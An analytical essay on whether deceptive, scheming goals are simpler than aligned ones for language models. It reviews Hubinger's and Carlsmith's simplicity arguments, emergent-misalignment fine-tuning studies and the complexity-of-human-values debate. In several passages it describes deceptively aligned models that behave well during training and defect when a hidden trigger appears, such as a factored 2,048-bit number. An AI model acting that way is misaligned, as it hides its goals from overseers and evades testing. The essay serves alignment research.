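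About half a year later, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and several colleagues, stated the condition explicitly, describing the relevant quantity as roughly "description complexity given a good world model". This changes the conclusion for pretraining, because predicting the next token requires enormous knowledge, but nearly all of it belongs to the world model. The goal of predicting well adds almost no complexity beyond that, so by this measure it can be about as simple as the simplest long-term goals.

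A predictive model also needs some idea of where its data come from, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". Hubinger and colleagues call this the model's "camera". A deceptive model needs a camera too, to tell how well it is achieving its own goal. They expect the comparison between the two models to depend mainly on which camera is simpler, and suggest collecting training data as straightforwardly as possible.

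Fine-tuning may shift the balance back, because it has to store a description of the desired behavior in the weights, whereas a prompt supplies that description. If the behavior is complicated, a model with a simple goal of its own that infers the behavior as it goes could have a shorter description than one that stores the behavior directly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats this as a serious problem but leaves open how likely it is. Its main example of a goal that stays complicated even with a perfect world model is "satisfy human preferences."

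### Fifty bits out of a trillion parameters

Carlsmith tries to estimate how many parameters a simpler goal could save. He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. A model that pursued a one-parameter goal and left out honesty would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of its capacity.

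The actual reduction in complexity should be far smaller, because a schemer (Carlsmith's word for a deceptively aligned model) still has to understand honesty to imitate it. The relevant measure is the complexity added by making a concept the model's goal once the model has the concept. This addition can be pictured as a pointer, an instruction to pursue whatever the model has stored at a given location.

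Suppose the model stores simpler concepts at lower-numbered locations. In Carlsmith's example, pleasure takes 23 parameters to represent and is at location 15, while the Japanese aesthetic idea of wabi-sabi takes 10,000 parameters and is at location 125,355. Writing 15 in binary takes 4 digits, and writing 125,355 takes 17. The concepts therefore differ by nearly 10,000 parameters, but the pointers to them differ by only 13 bits.

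Carlsmith then supposes that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own label, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If the pointer to an aligned goal is of average length and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

Carlsmith doubts that this picture deserves much weight. The instruction "go for that" is the same for a complex concept as for a simple one, so it isn't clear why pointing at the complex one should take more bits. He thinks the best version of the simplicity argument doesn't assume that simpler concepts take fewer bits to point at. Some concepts may be easier than others to turn into goals, for whatever reason, and schemers have more concepts to choose from. If the training goal were at location 12,634 and some goal that motivates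 scheming were among the first 100, the schemer's pointer would be at least 7 bits shorter.

Carlsmith also points out that if training selected very strongly for simplicity and the order of learning didn't matter, it should produce schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal, perhaps "maximize hydrogen", even if hydrogen never came up in training. He finds that implausible. One could reply that concepts prominent in training are easier to turn into goals, but that would also favor the intended goal, which is among the most prominent. He concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference may be quite small.

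A small share of a model's capacity could still determine which goal it learns, for example if each additional bit halves the chance that training finds a solution.

| Difference in description length | Share of a trillion-parameter model, at one parameter per bit | Odds in favor of the simpler goal |
|---|---|---|
| 7 bits | 7 trillionths | 128 to 1 |
| 13 bits | 13 trillionths | 8,192 to 1 |
| 50 bits | 50 trillionths | about 10¹⁵ to 1 |

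Carlsmith mentions the Levin bound, a theorem that seems to support this halving rule. Under the bound, randomly chosen weights implement a function f with probability at most 2^(−K(f) + c), where K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant that doesn't depend on f. This is weak support for the table. The bound is an upper limit, so a simple function may also be improbable, and the constant could easily exceed 50 bits. The theorem also concerns random weights and absolute complexity, while fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model. Carlsmith suspects the bound may be close to trivial. He also doesn't assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity, though he understands Hubinger to assume this.

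### Whether a goal has a place of its own

Subtracting the world model and the planner leaves a goal only if the goal is a separate component. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay from the AI Optimists blog, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope deny that it is. In their view, an AI system learns many habits that depend on context, and describing its goal is a way of summarizing patterns in its behavior. Training a whole network for one job usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts, so they see little reason to expect a separate "goal slot" with changeable contents.

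They add that even an explicit internal objective may be a poor guide to behavior. Suppose a hospital system asks a language model for many possible surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With a very large number of plans to choose from, the system would pick ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, and would be unlikely to produce cunning schemes for avoiding lawsuits. The short description "minimize lawsuits" would fit the component that selects plans but would be misleading about how the whole system behaves.

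Belrose and Pope also object to Hubinger's counting argument, which is that many more possible goals lead to deception than to honest pursuit of the training goal. They reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should almost never generalize. In one experiment they cite, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 answers are wrong almost everywhere else, but the trained network also solved new problems. This is a strong reason not to infer probabilities from counts alone. The objection does not apply to Hubinger's comparison of the simplest goal of each kind, because that comparison does not rely on counting.

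Their last point is that if a code gives short descriptions to the solutions training is likely to find, then "training prefers simple solutions" is true by definition and predicts nothing. The claim becomes testable only if researchers measure each candidate's complexity before training produces one of them.

Carlsmith also has doubts about the goal slot. He notes that a schemer has to reason about when to comply and when to defect, which might need additional parameters. If so, a shorter goal could come with a longer planner. Comparing whole behaviors avoids this problem because it doesn't require separating the goal from the planner.

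### Emergent misalignment

Language models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data allow this kind of comparison because the data fit two behaviors equally well. A model trained on bad medical advice might learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to be harmful in general. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that chat models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". They called this emergent misalignment.

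Later that year, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner and colleagues replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced the effect with rank-1 adapters on only nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The broad behavior therefore has a minimal rank of 1, the lowest possible. That alone can't show that it is simpler than the narrow behavior, whose minimal rank might also be 1.

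A preference for conditional simplicity would explain the spread. A pretrained model already represents harmfulness in general, and "be harmful, but only about medicine" adds a restriction to that idea. A later study by Soligo and colleagues found that training reaches the general solution more easily than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. Efficiency and stability are related to complexity, but neither is a description length.

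In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules in search of a narrow solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the risky financial advice and looked for any run that had a similar or lower training loss than another but better behavior on other subjects. They found no meaningful case, and the largest apparent advantage shrank steadily as they added test questions, as chance differences do. This is modest evidence that the narrow solution is hard to reach. All the runs used the same starting weights and data, and none directly rewarded the model for staying harmless on other subjects, so they could all have missed a simple narrow solution.

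Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning predict how harmless its answers to that question will be afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, whether the activations came from the pretrained model or its instruction-tuned version. The training data must account for some of the rest, since different narrow datasets affected the same questions differently. Surprisingly, even a dataset of only the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted answers did.

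*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives the simpler explanation that fine-tuning changes a model's answers most on prompts it represents similarly to the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These correlations are for groups of up to 20 prompts and for the layer that gave the best correlation, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

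They then rewrote the training data in a different format while keeping the content. For example, the bad medical advice became code that returned the same advice. Misalignment was lower by 52.5% on average when the data were in code format. A preference for the simplest idea consistent with the data doesn't obviously predict this, because both versions express the same harmful idea. The result fits better if the model treats "bad advice" and "bad code" as different things to learn.

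This result supports the criticism that the spread across domains is overstated. Betley and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the questions they featured, but only 5.7% of the time on a set fixed in advance. A version of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests reached 5.2% on that set. The later datasets produced stronger effects, but they consist of requests for advice, as do many of the test questions. Going from bad medical advice to bad relationship advice changes the subject much more than the kind of request.

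The number of examples needed to undo misalignment can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models seemed to recover almost at once after fine-tuning on a few aligned examples, but much of this apparent recovery came from a difference in response length between the datasets. After the researchers matched the lengths, the models repeatedly cycled between misalignment and realignment. An example count taken before the lengths were matched would have made good behavior look much simpler than one taken afterward.

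### Measuring two behaviors, then letting them compete

A more direct test measures each behavior separately before training chooses between them:

1. Measure the codelength of each behavior on its own, starting from the same pretrained model.
2. Train a fresh copy of that model on examples that fit both behaviors.
3. Test it on inputs where the two behaviors give different answers.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) did this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* with classifiers that judge whether sentences are grammatical. In one of their 20 tasks, the true rule is that the verb agrees with its subject. A shortcut also works on the training examples, because the noun just before the verb is always singular in the grammatical ones. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" satisfies both the rule and the shortcut, but changing "wound" to "wounds" makes it satisfy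 only the shortcut.

They measured the prequential codelength of the rule and of the shortcut for each model. Then they trained on 2,000 examples and varied the share that contradicted the shortcut, from none to half. For each task, they recorded the smallest share at which the model followed the rule almost perfectly. If conditional complexity ranks the two behaviors correctly, this share should be smaller when the rule's codelength is shorter relative to the shortcut's. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the smallest share.

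| Model | Shortcut's codelength divided by the rule's | Rule's codelength alone | Shortcut's codelength alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 | −0.27 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.45 |

Comparing the two behaviors' codelengths predicted the outcome at least as well as either codelength alone. When the rule was easier than the shortcut, models learned the rule even if no training example separated the two. This is the best evidence for ranking candidates by conditional complexity, although Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that the codelengths caused models to learn one behavior rather than the other.

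Codelength measures how quickly a model learns something, which can differ greatly from the length of its description. In a preliminary experiment, a small network without pretraining had to classify 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The rule "the sequence contains a 1" had a codelength of 0.29 kilobits, and "the first number equals the last" had one of 398 kilobits. Guessing would have taken only 200 kilobits, so the longer codelength mostly reflects confident mistakes by a network that struggled to learn the rule. Both rules fit in a line of code, so the measure in Hubinger's argument, the length of the program, would rank them as nearly equal. Their codelengths differed more than a thousandfold, and the network's behavior matched that ranking. It ignored a shortcut in favor of the easy rule after very little contradicting evidence, but kept using the shortcut in place of the hard rule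 even when much of the data contradicted it.

The same approach works under reinforcement learning, at least on a small scale. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive film reviews when the prompt had a certain feature and negative ones when it did not. In one task, the feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut the model could learn instead was the word "review" before the rating. When every training prompt had both or neither, the reward on prompts with only one of them rose with the relative codelength.

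The share of training prompts that had to contradict the shortcut rose with the difficulty of the feature, from 1% in one task to 5% in the rating task and 50% in a task that involved counting spaces. Cruz and colleagues excluded runs in which training failed to produce a good policy, and they tested only one shortcut at a time. Results were mixed on prompts that had the rewarded feature but not the shortcut, so a model that had stopped relying on the shortcut had not always learned the intended rule.

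### How the amount of data changes the winner

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain why the simpler behavior doesn't always win. They treat training as a search for the shortest total message:

total length = bits to describe the solution + N × extra bits per example

Here N is the number of training examples, and the extra bits measure how much worse the solution predicts the labels than the true probabilities would. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.1 extra bits per example, while the true rule takes 1,100 bits to describe and needs no extra bits. The shortcut has the shorter total below 10,000 examples, and the rule does above that.

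Marty and colleagues tested this on images of colored digits, where a network had to say whether the digit was large or small. The color was easy to learn but unreliable, the shape was reliable, and a small watermark was very informative but hard to learn. They estimated each clue's description length by prequential coding and predicted the dataset sizes at which networks would switch from one clue to another. The predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976. With more data, networks moved from color to shape in one setup and from shape to the watermark in another. These networks started from random weights, so the result concerns simplicity for an untrained network. Marty and colleagues expect pretraining to make complex solutions available with less data, but did not test this.

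Hubinger assumes that his three kinds of model all score perfectly, so the second term of the formula is the same for each, and no amount of data can overcome the advantage of the shortest goal. If the simpler goal fits even slightly worse, more data can remove that advantage. Carlsmith's maximum saving of 50 bits disappears after 50,000 examples if the simpler goal needs one thousandth of a bit more per example. This calculation would be exact only if training acted like an ideal compressor, but it shows that small differences in fit can matter as much as small differences in length.

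### Goals that pass the same tests

The direct test needs inputs on which the candidate goals call for different behavior. Without them, every measure is the same for both goals, because whatever reaches the threshold for one also reaches it for the other. This happens with "move right" and "get the coin" on CoinRun's training levels.

Hubinger describes an aligned model and a deceptive one that behave identically throughout training and differ only when the deceptive model has an opportunity to act on its own goal. Testing on more inputs may not tell them apart. In reply to a commenter, Hubinger points out that recognizing an unusual situation can be easier than creating one. For example, a model could behave well until it sees the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. It could check them by multiplying, but testers who can't factor the number can't create that input.

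Belrose and Pope draw a different lesson from such cases. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. The two are nearly always the same in the frog's natural surroundings, and Belrose and Pope hold that there is no further fact about which one the frog is really after. On their view, a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goals in every sense that matters. This view helps little with situations that arise in use but not in testing. A frog in a room full of black pellets would either snap at them or not, whatever one calls its goal, and measurements taken among flies don't predict which.

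### Rankings at different checkpoints

Conditional complexity depends on the model, so it can rank the same two behaviors differently at different points in training. Absolute complexity gives each behavior one number, so it can't account for differences between models. In experiments by Lovering and colleagues, BERT and T5 learned all 20 grammatical rules when trained on each rule separately. A network with pretrained word vectors but no other pretraining learned only 11.

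Image models also tend to learn features that are easy to decode from their starting weights. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes an experiment by Hermann and Lampinen in which networks could use either of two equally informative features. The networks usually came to represent the one that was easier to decode before training.

The ranking of goals by conditional complexity may reverse as a model becomes more capable. Kirk notes that a deceptive model has to plan over long periods and understand that it is in training. Early in training a model can do neither, so a deceptive goal would require a long addition to its weights. Later the model has both abilities, and the addition may be short. The intended goal also becomes easier to specify as the model's understanding improves. Which goal is simpler at a given checkpoint depends on which of these changes happens faster.

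Hubinger separates two cases for this reason. If training tends to reach the same result by any route, the complexities at the end matter most. If the route matters, a goal that is simplest at an early checkpoint may become established and stay, even if another would later have a shorter description. Each step of fine-tuning also changes the weights on which the measurement depends. Post-training shortened the programs that SmolLM3 needed for mathematics, and training toward one goal should likewise make that goal simpler given the new weights. A ranking measured before fine-tuning therefore describes the first steps best, and researchers would have to repeat the measurement at later checkpoints to learn whether the order had changed.

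## Whether human values are simple given a pretrained model

Hubinger and colleagues gave "satisfy human preferences" as their main example of a goal that stays complicated even with a perfect world model. If they are right, fine-tuning has to add a great deal of information to make a model pursue human values, but if pretraining already supplies most of it, a short instruction might be enough. The claim that human values are complex is older than large language models and originally concerned absolute complexity.

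### The thesis before language models

In *Complexity of value* (Arbital, 2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an AI would need preferences with high Kolmogorov complexity to do the right things "without further looking at humans" once it is built. In his view, an AI with a goal short enough to write down would not do acceptably well.

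Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. He argues that these do not reduce to one another. An AI that maximized only happiness might give people a little more freedom if it could make only small changes, because freedom makes people slightly happier. With more power, it would instead create a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

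Intrinsic complexity, one of three propositions that together imply the thesis, is the claim that values consist of many independent facts. Yudkowsky imagines programmers explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, then a person in a simulated world. Each time, the programmers have to add something that their earlier answers did not imply.

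Incompressibility means that no short principle generates all these facts. Yudkowsky argues that most 1,000-byte strings have no much shorter description, and that fewer than 1 in 1,024 can shrink to 990 bytes. The share is in fact below 1 in 10²³, because ten bytes are 80 bits. But this figure applies to strings chosen at random, and human values may be like the digits of π, which look random but can be generated by a short program. The argument is a reason to doubt any particular short formula for human values, though Yudkowsky grants that no general proof rules out every such formula.

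Fragility means that a nearly complete specification of human values can be worthless. If 1,000 bytes specify worthwhile happiness exactly, an AI with 950 of them might produce 0% of the value rather than 95%. The missing bytes might encode the requirement that someone be conscious to experience the good life.

If a value is fragile, its score on a plot of score against program length, like those of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, would stay near zero until the program was almost complete. Values could be complex without being fragile, in which case each addition to the program would improve the score somewhat, as extra training examples usually do.

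### Whether a language model meets the condition

Yudkowsky's condition that the AI does not look at humans rules out only additional data after its makers have finished. A pretrained model with frozen weights can therefore meet it, even though the model was trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The thesis seems true of such a model, since whatever it has learned about values is spread over billions of weights and doesn't fit on a page of code.

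Yudkowsky also limits the thesis to solutions that are not "meta". In a comment under the article, he explains that a meta solution adds a level of indirection, such as an AI that learns values from labeled data and asks about ambiguities. The article concludes that complex values call for an AI that learns them, so language models are not a counterexample and are closer to an instance of the approach the article recommends.

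The article's formal statement makes the thesis depend on which resources can be used without adding to the description's length. It excludes a small program that would rerun evolution until something like humanity appeared, because this would take unrealistic amounts of computation and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. If that program were allowed, human values might have a very short description. Pretrained weights also shorten the description, and developers can obtain them, so the practical question is how much a developer has to add to them.

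### An exchange about concepts

Nate Soares of MIRI argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI indifferent to people would kill them as a side effect of using the world's resources. He adds that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, and refers readers to the fragility of value.

A commenter asked why language models, which seem to care about people more than a little, are not evidence against the complexity thesis. They noted that most of the essays on fragility predate GPT-3 and fine-tuning on human feedback. They argued that fine-tuning no longer has to hit such a narrow target because a pretrained model has a lot of common sense. They concluded that the thesis was no longer obviously true and needed a modern defense.

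Soares agreed that the term "algorithmic complexity" was misleading there. He wrote that the important question is whether the right concept of value is simple in the language of the AI's concepts, which depend on everything it has observed. Value could be complex in an ordinary programming language but simple given those observations. Soares does not expect this, but if it happened, he would say that value had been complex and that this had not been a great obstacle, though he would not object to someone else calling value simple. Both sides thus accept conditional complexity as the relevant measure.

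Soares and the commenter disagree about whether models have the right concept. Soares compares models to monkeys, which often act in ways that spread their genes, even making sacrifices when enough close relatives benefit, but have no concept of genetic fitness that anyone could make them pursue. A model that voices human moral intuitions might likewise have no clean concept of what would be good for all sentient beings. The commenter replied that humans don't have one either, and that models will probably learn the ordinary concept of human values about as well as most people do. Monkeys cannot reason about genes at all, whereas a language model can already discuss theories of value.

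The commenter has the better argument about what models can represent. Soares's stronger point is that a model will also learn many neighboring concepts, such as what people think they want, or what their choices reveal about them, including their moral failings. Picking one concept out of 1,024 takes only 10 bits, but those bits have to come from examples on which the concepts disagree. If the labelers reward whatever they think they want, every label fits the concept "what people think they want" at least as well as the intended one. More labels of the same kind would not help, as with the weather system that reports whatever its evaluators would mark as true.

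### From 100 megabytes to a terabyte

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, combines several rough calculations to estimate that complexity at 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes.

| What the calculation counts | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| What parents need to know to raise children reasonably well | 100 megabytes |
| Ten 1,000-page books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, for one species | 100 megabytes to 1 gigabyte |
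| The genomes of humans and their crops, with basic biochemical and climate data | 10 gigabytes |
| A hundred 1,000-page books on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine and sociology | 100 gigabytes to 1 terabyte |

The genome figure is an upper bound for a computer with unlimited power, which could simulate human societies and study what they value. The post sets it aside because even a very advanced AI might not be able to do the computation, and the post is about what an AI only slightly more capable than people could use. The low estimates come from cases in which one being looks after another without knowing everything about it. It would be a poor outcome if an AI treated people as zookeepers treat animals, but according to the post it would be far better than extinction, particularly since the AI could learn from people's complaints.

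The estimate therefore has a low performance threshold. It covers the information an AI would need at the start to keep learning human values without first doing something terrible. The post suggests that a complete model of human values, in any usable format, might be vast.

The post leaves the language model out of its count because developers will build one anyway. But it counts whole books, and a model trained on much of the world's text will already know most of their contents. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2 to compress Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. At that rate, 100 megabytes of text would shrink to about 9. A list of titles would be much smaller still, and the post suggests supplying a bibliography instead of the data. Ten thousand titles at 60 bytes each take 600 kilobytes, compared with 100 gigabytes or more for the books.

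So 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes is closer to an estimate of absolute complexity than of what a developer would have to add. A comment on the post makes the same distinction, arguing that human values are much less complex relative to a snapshot of the Internet, and that this relative complexity is much more relevant to an AI whose goals such data have shaped. The comment gives no figure.

### Representing, pointing and acting

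People who disagree about whether values are simple are often counting different things.

**Bits to represent values** measure the information a system needs to judge outcomes roughly as people do. Pretraining supplies most of it. If a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights judges well, that information takes at most about 10¹¹ bits. This bound is very loose because the weights also store everything else the model knows.

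**Bits to point at values** measure the information needed to pick out the right concept in a model that already has it. This may be tiny, as with Carlsmith's pointers of at most 50 bits on average. The sentence "Do what thoughtful people would approve of." takes 344 bits as plain text, and fewer when encoded with the model's own probabilities. An earlier Arbital page by MIRI's writers, which Matthew Barnett quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), similarly suggests that a rule for working out human values from all available evidence may be much simpler than the values themselves. It adds that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a rule had quickly failed.

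The bits needed to make a model act on human values are the information training has to add so that the model's concept of those values governs what it does, including in situations nobody tested. A short prompt that makes a model behave well on a test gives an upper bound only on the bits needed to pass that test, since a model with other goals can pass it too.

Emergent misalignment suggests that a few bits can be enough to change which concept governs a model's behavior. Rank-1 adapters on nine layers made a helpful model broadly harmful, presumably without removing its knowledge of right and wrong. This is encouraging if a similarly small change can make a model behave well, but it also means a small change may undo good behavior.

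### Understanding was never the hard part

The standard reply from MIRI's researchers to the claim that language models refute their arguments is often summarized as "the genie knows but doesn't care". They argue that any sufficiently capable AI would learn what people value, and that the difficulty is making it want the same things. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, gives the example of people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. Soares has written that most of the problem is directing powerful cognition at anything at all.

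Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected AIs to fail to understand human values. But he recalls that its researchers did expect it to be hard to obtain an explicit function that takes a description of an outcome and returns a judgment close to an ordinary person's. A system that understands human values does not necessarily provide such a function, because it could lie about them or stay silent. Barnett argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, came close to providing one for outcomes described in text. He concludes that this part of the problem is easier than MIRI portrayed it.

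Barnett's standard is "about as good as humans". He defends it with Yudkowsky's essay on the hidden complexity of wishes, in which a genie asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building does so in a way that kills her. Yudkowsky describes the information missing from the wish as all the judgments the wisher would make, which the wisher's brain contains. Barnett takes this to mean that the genie needs only an ordinary person's judgment, not an idealized one.

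Developers could always have asked a person for such judgments, but a training program can consult a model millions of times. In the opening post of *Fragility of value vs LLMs*, another forum discussion, the writer expects that a future model fine-tuned on many moral opinions would judge reasonably well whether people would find a described world more beautiful than today's. The writer concedes that such a model would be vulnerable to adversarial examples and extreme situations. A reply argues that the problem is building this understanding into an optimization process, which is harder than getting an AI to understand values.

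Optimization changes the inputs a model has to judge, and a task's complexity depends on its inputs. Suppose a model is 99.9% accurate on randomly chosen outcomes but rates every outcome it misjudges as perfect. If a planner generates 10,000 candidate plans and carries out the one with the highest rating, about ten of the candidates will be misjudged, and the planner will very probably choose one of them unless enough good plans also get perfect ratings. A pretrained model may therefore need almost no additional information to judge ordinary outcomes, but a great deal to judge the outcomes a strong optimizer would find. GPT-4's answers to ordinary moral questions are evidence only about judging ordinary outcomes.

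### Preferences written as principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), by Arduin Findeis and colleagues, tries to compress human preferences into text. It starts with pairs of responses and a record of which one people preferred. A language model proposes short principles that could explain the choices, and the method keeps the ones that explain them best. The score is the share of the original choices that a language model reproduces when given the principles.

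This score translates into bits. Without any information, each choice between two responses takes 1 bit to encode. As an invented example, suppose a model reproduces 65% of the choices with no principles and 75% with a list of principles that takes 400 bits to encode. If its confidence matches its accuracy, it needs 0.93 bits per choice without the list and 0.81 with it. The list saves about 0.12 bits per choice, so including it shortens the total encoding only if there are more than roughly 3,300 choices.

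The remaining quarter of the choices is difficult to interpret. Some of it is noise, since people disagree with one another and with themselves. Some may be real preferences that no short principle captures, and Yudkowsky's thesis concerns these. Comparing the score with how often two people agree on the same pair would help separate the two. A high score would still show only that the choices are predictable, and choices between chatbot responses may depend as much on length and style as on values. Findeis and colleagues suggest using the principles to find undesirable biases in the people who made the choices.

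### Counting the dimensions of values

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post, proposes that human values have few dimensions because evolution had to control behavior through a small number of channels. Its argument uses a theorem by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng on learning a reward function from demonstrations. If the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, the theorem guarantees performance close to the expert's with a number of demonstrations m of

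m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/q)

Here ε is the tolerated shortfall in performance, q is the probability of failure, and γ determines how far ahead the agent looks. With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.05, the formula gives the following numbers.

| How far ahead the agent looks | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

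The post concludes that 20 billion demonstrations would be hopeless and that a low dimension could make values learnable. But the theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, which the post treats as necessary. A better method might need far fewer in either column, so the table cannot show that high-dimensional values are out of reach.

The theorem also takes the features as given. One of the ten might be "people are free", which is complicated to define from scratch. A commenter on the post makes this point about the finding that a single direction inside a model can control how harmful its answers are. Models probably have one direction for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one 16-bit number. The direction works because the rest of the model already represents the concept. The number of dimensions is therefore evidence about how much information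 it takes to point to a concept, but it doesn't show how complex the concept is.

The post cites two studies. One split preferences into 2,048 directions, ordered by how much variation each explained, and found that most of the best-performing directions among the first 100 came before the 40th. The other reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training with 4 components, which accounted for about 15% of the variance. Storing 4 such components at 16 bits per number takes about 262,000 bits in a model whose internal state has 4,096 numbers, so a low-dimensional change can still have a fairly long description. Both studies measure the preferences in their training data, which may leave out values that seldom affect which of two responses people prefer.

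The post suggests a better test, measuring how well a model predicts people's choices as the number of comparisons grows. The number at which accuracy levels off would be a sample complexity for values, and it should be roughly 150 if values have about ten dimensions.

### The last few percent

How simple human values look depends heavily on how accurate the model has to be. Suppose human values were 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions, and a pretrained model answered 90% of them correctly, with 90% confidence in each answer. Rate-distortion theory, which covers compression that tolerates some errors, gives the fewest bits needed to raise the model's accuracy to a given level. The right-hand column assumes that 20 of the questions are essential and that errors fall at random.

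| Answers correct | Bits to add | Chance that all 20 essential answers are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 12% |
| 95% | 183 | 36% |
| 99% | 388 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 458 | 98% |
| 100% | 469 | 100% |

At a 90% threshold, values have zero conditional complexity in this example, but an AI that acted on them would very likely get something essential wrong. A researcher who measured the average score would consider the problem solved. If all 1,000 answers were essential, an AI with 99.9% accuracy would still have only a 37% chance of getting them all right.

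Yudkowsky compares values to a phone number, where getting 90% of the digits right does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. The LessWrong post with the byte estimates replies that fields such as medicine and parenting have a small core of essentials and many less important details. A doctor who has memorized 99.99% of a textbook but believes that strychnine cures colds is dangerous, though most mistakes are less dangerous than that. If the essentials are few, a developer can specify them first. Correcting the 20 essential answers in the example takes about 9 bits if the model can already identify those questions, and about 150 if the developer has to list them.

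This reply is persuasive for fields in which people have made the mistakes and learned which ones are fatal. It is weaker for an AI that changes the world in ways nobody has tried, since no textbook lists the essentials for such changes. The post assumes an AI that acts cautiously while it is still learning, and how to build one is a separate problem.

The camps also judge success by different standards. Barnett's standard is the judgment of an average person. In his article, Yudkowsky requires a share of the value the future could contain, such as 90% or even 20%. In a later essay that Barnett quotes, Yudkowsky requires less in one respect, only that an AI not kill everyone, but with a probability close to 1. GPT-4's moral answers could meet Barnett's standard and still be little evidence about either of Yudkowsky's, because an AI can agree with people on nearly every question but fail on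 the few that determine whether they survive.
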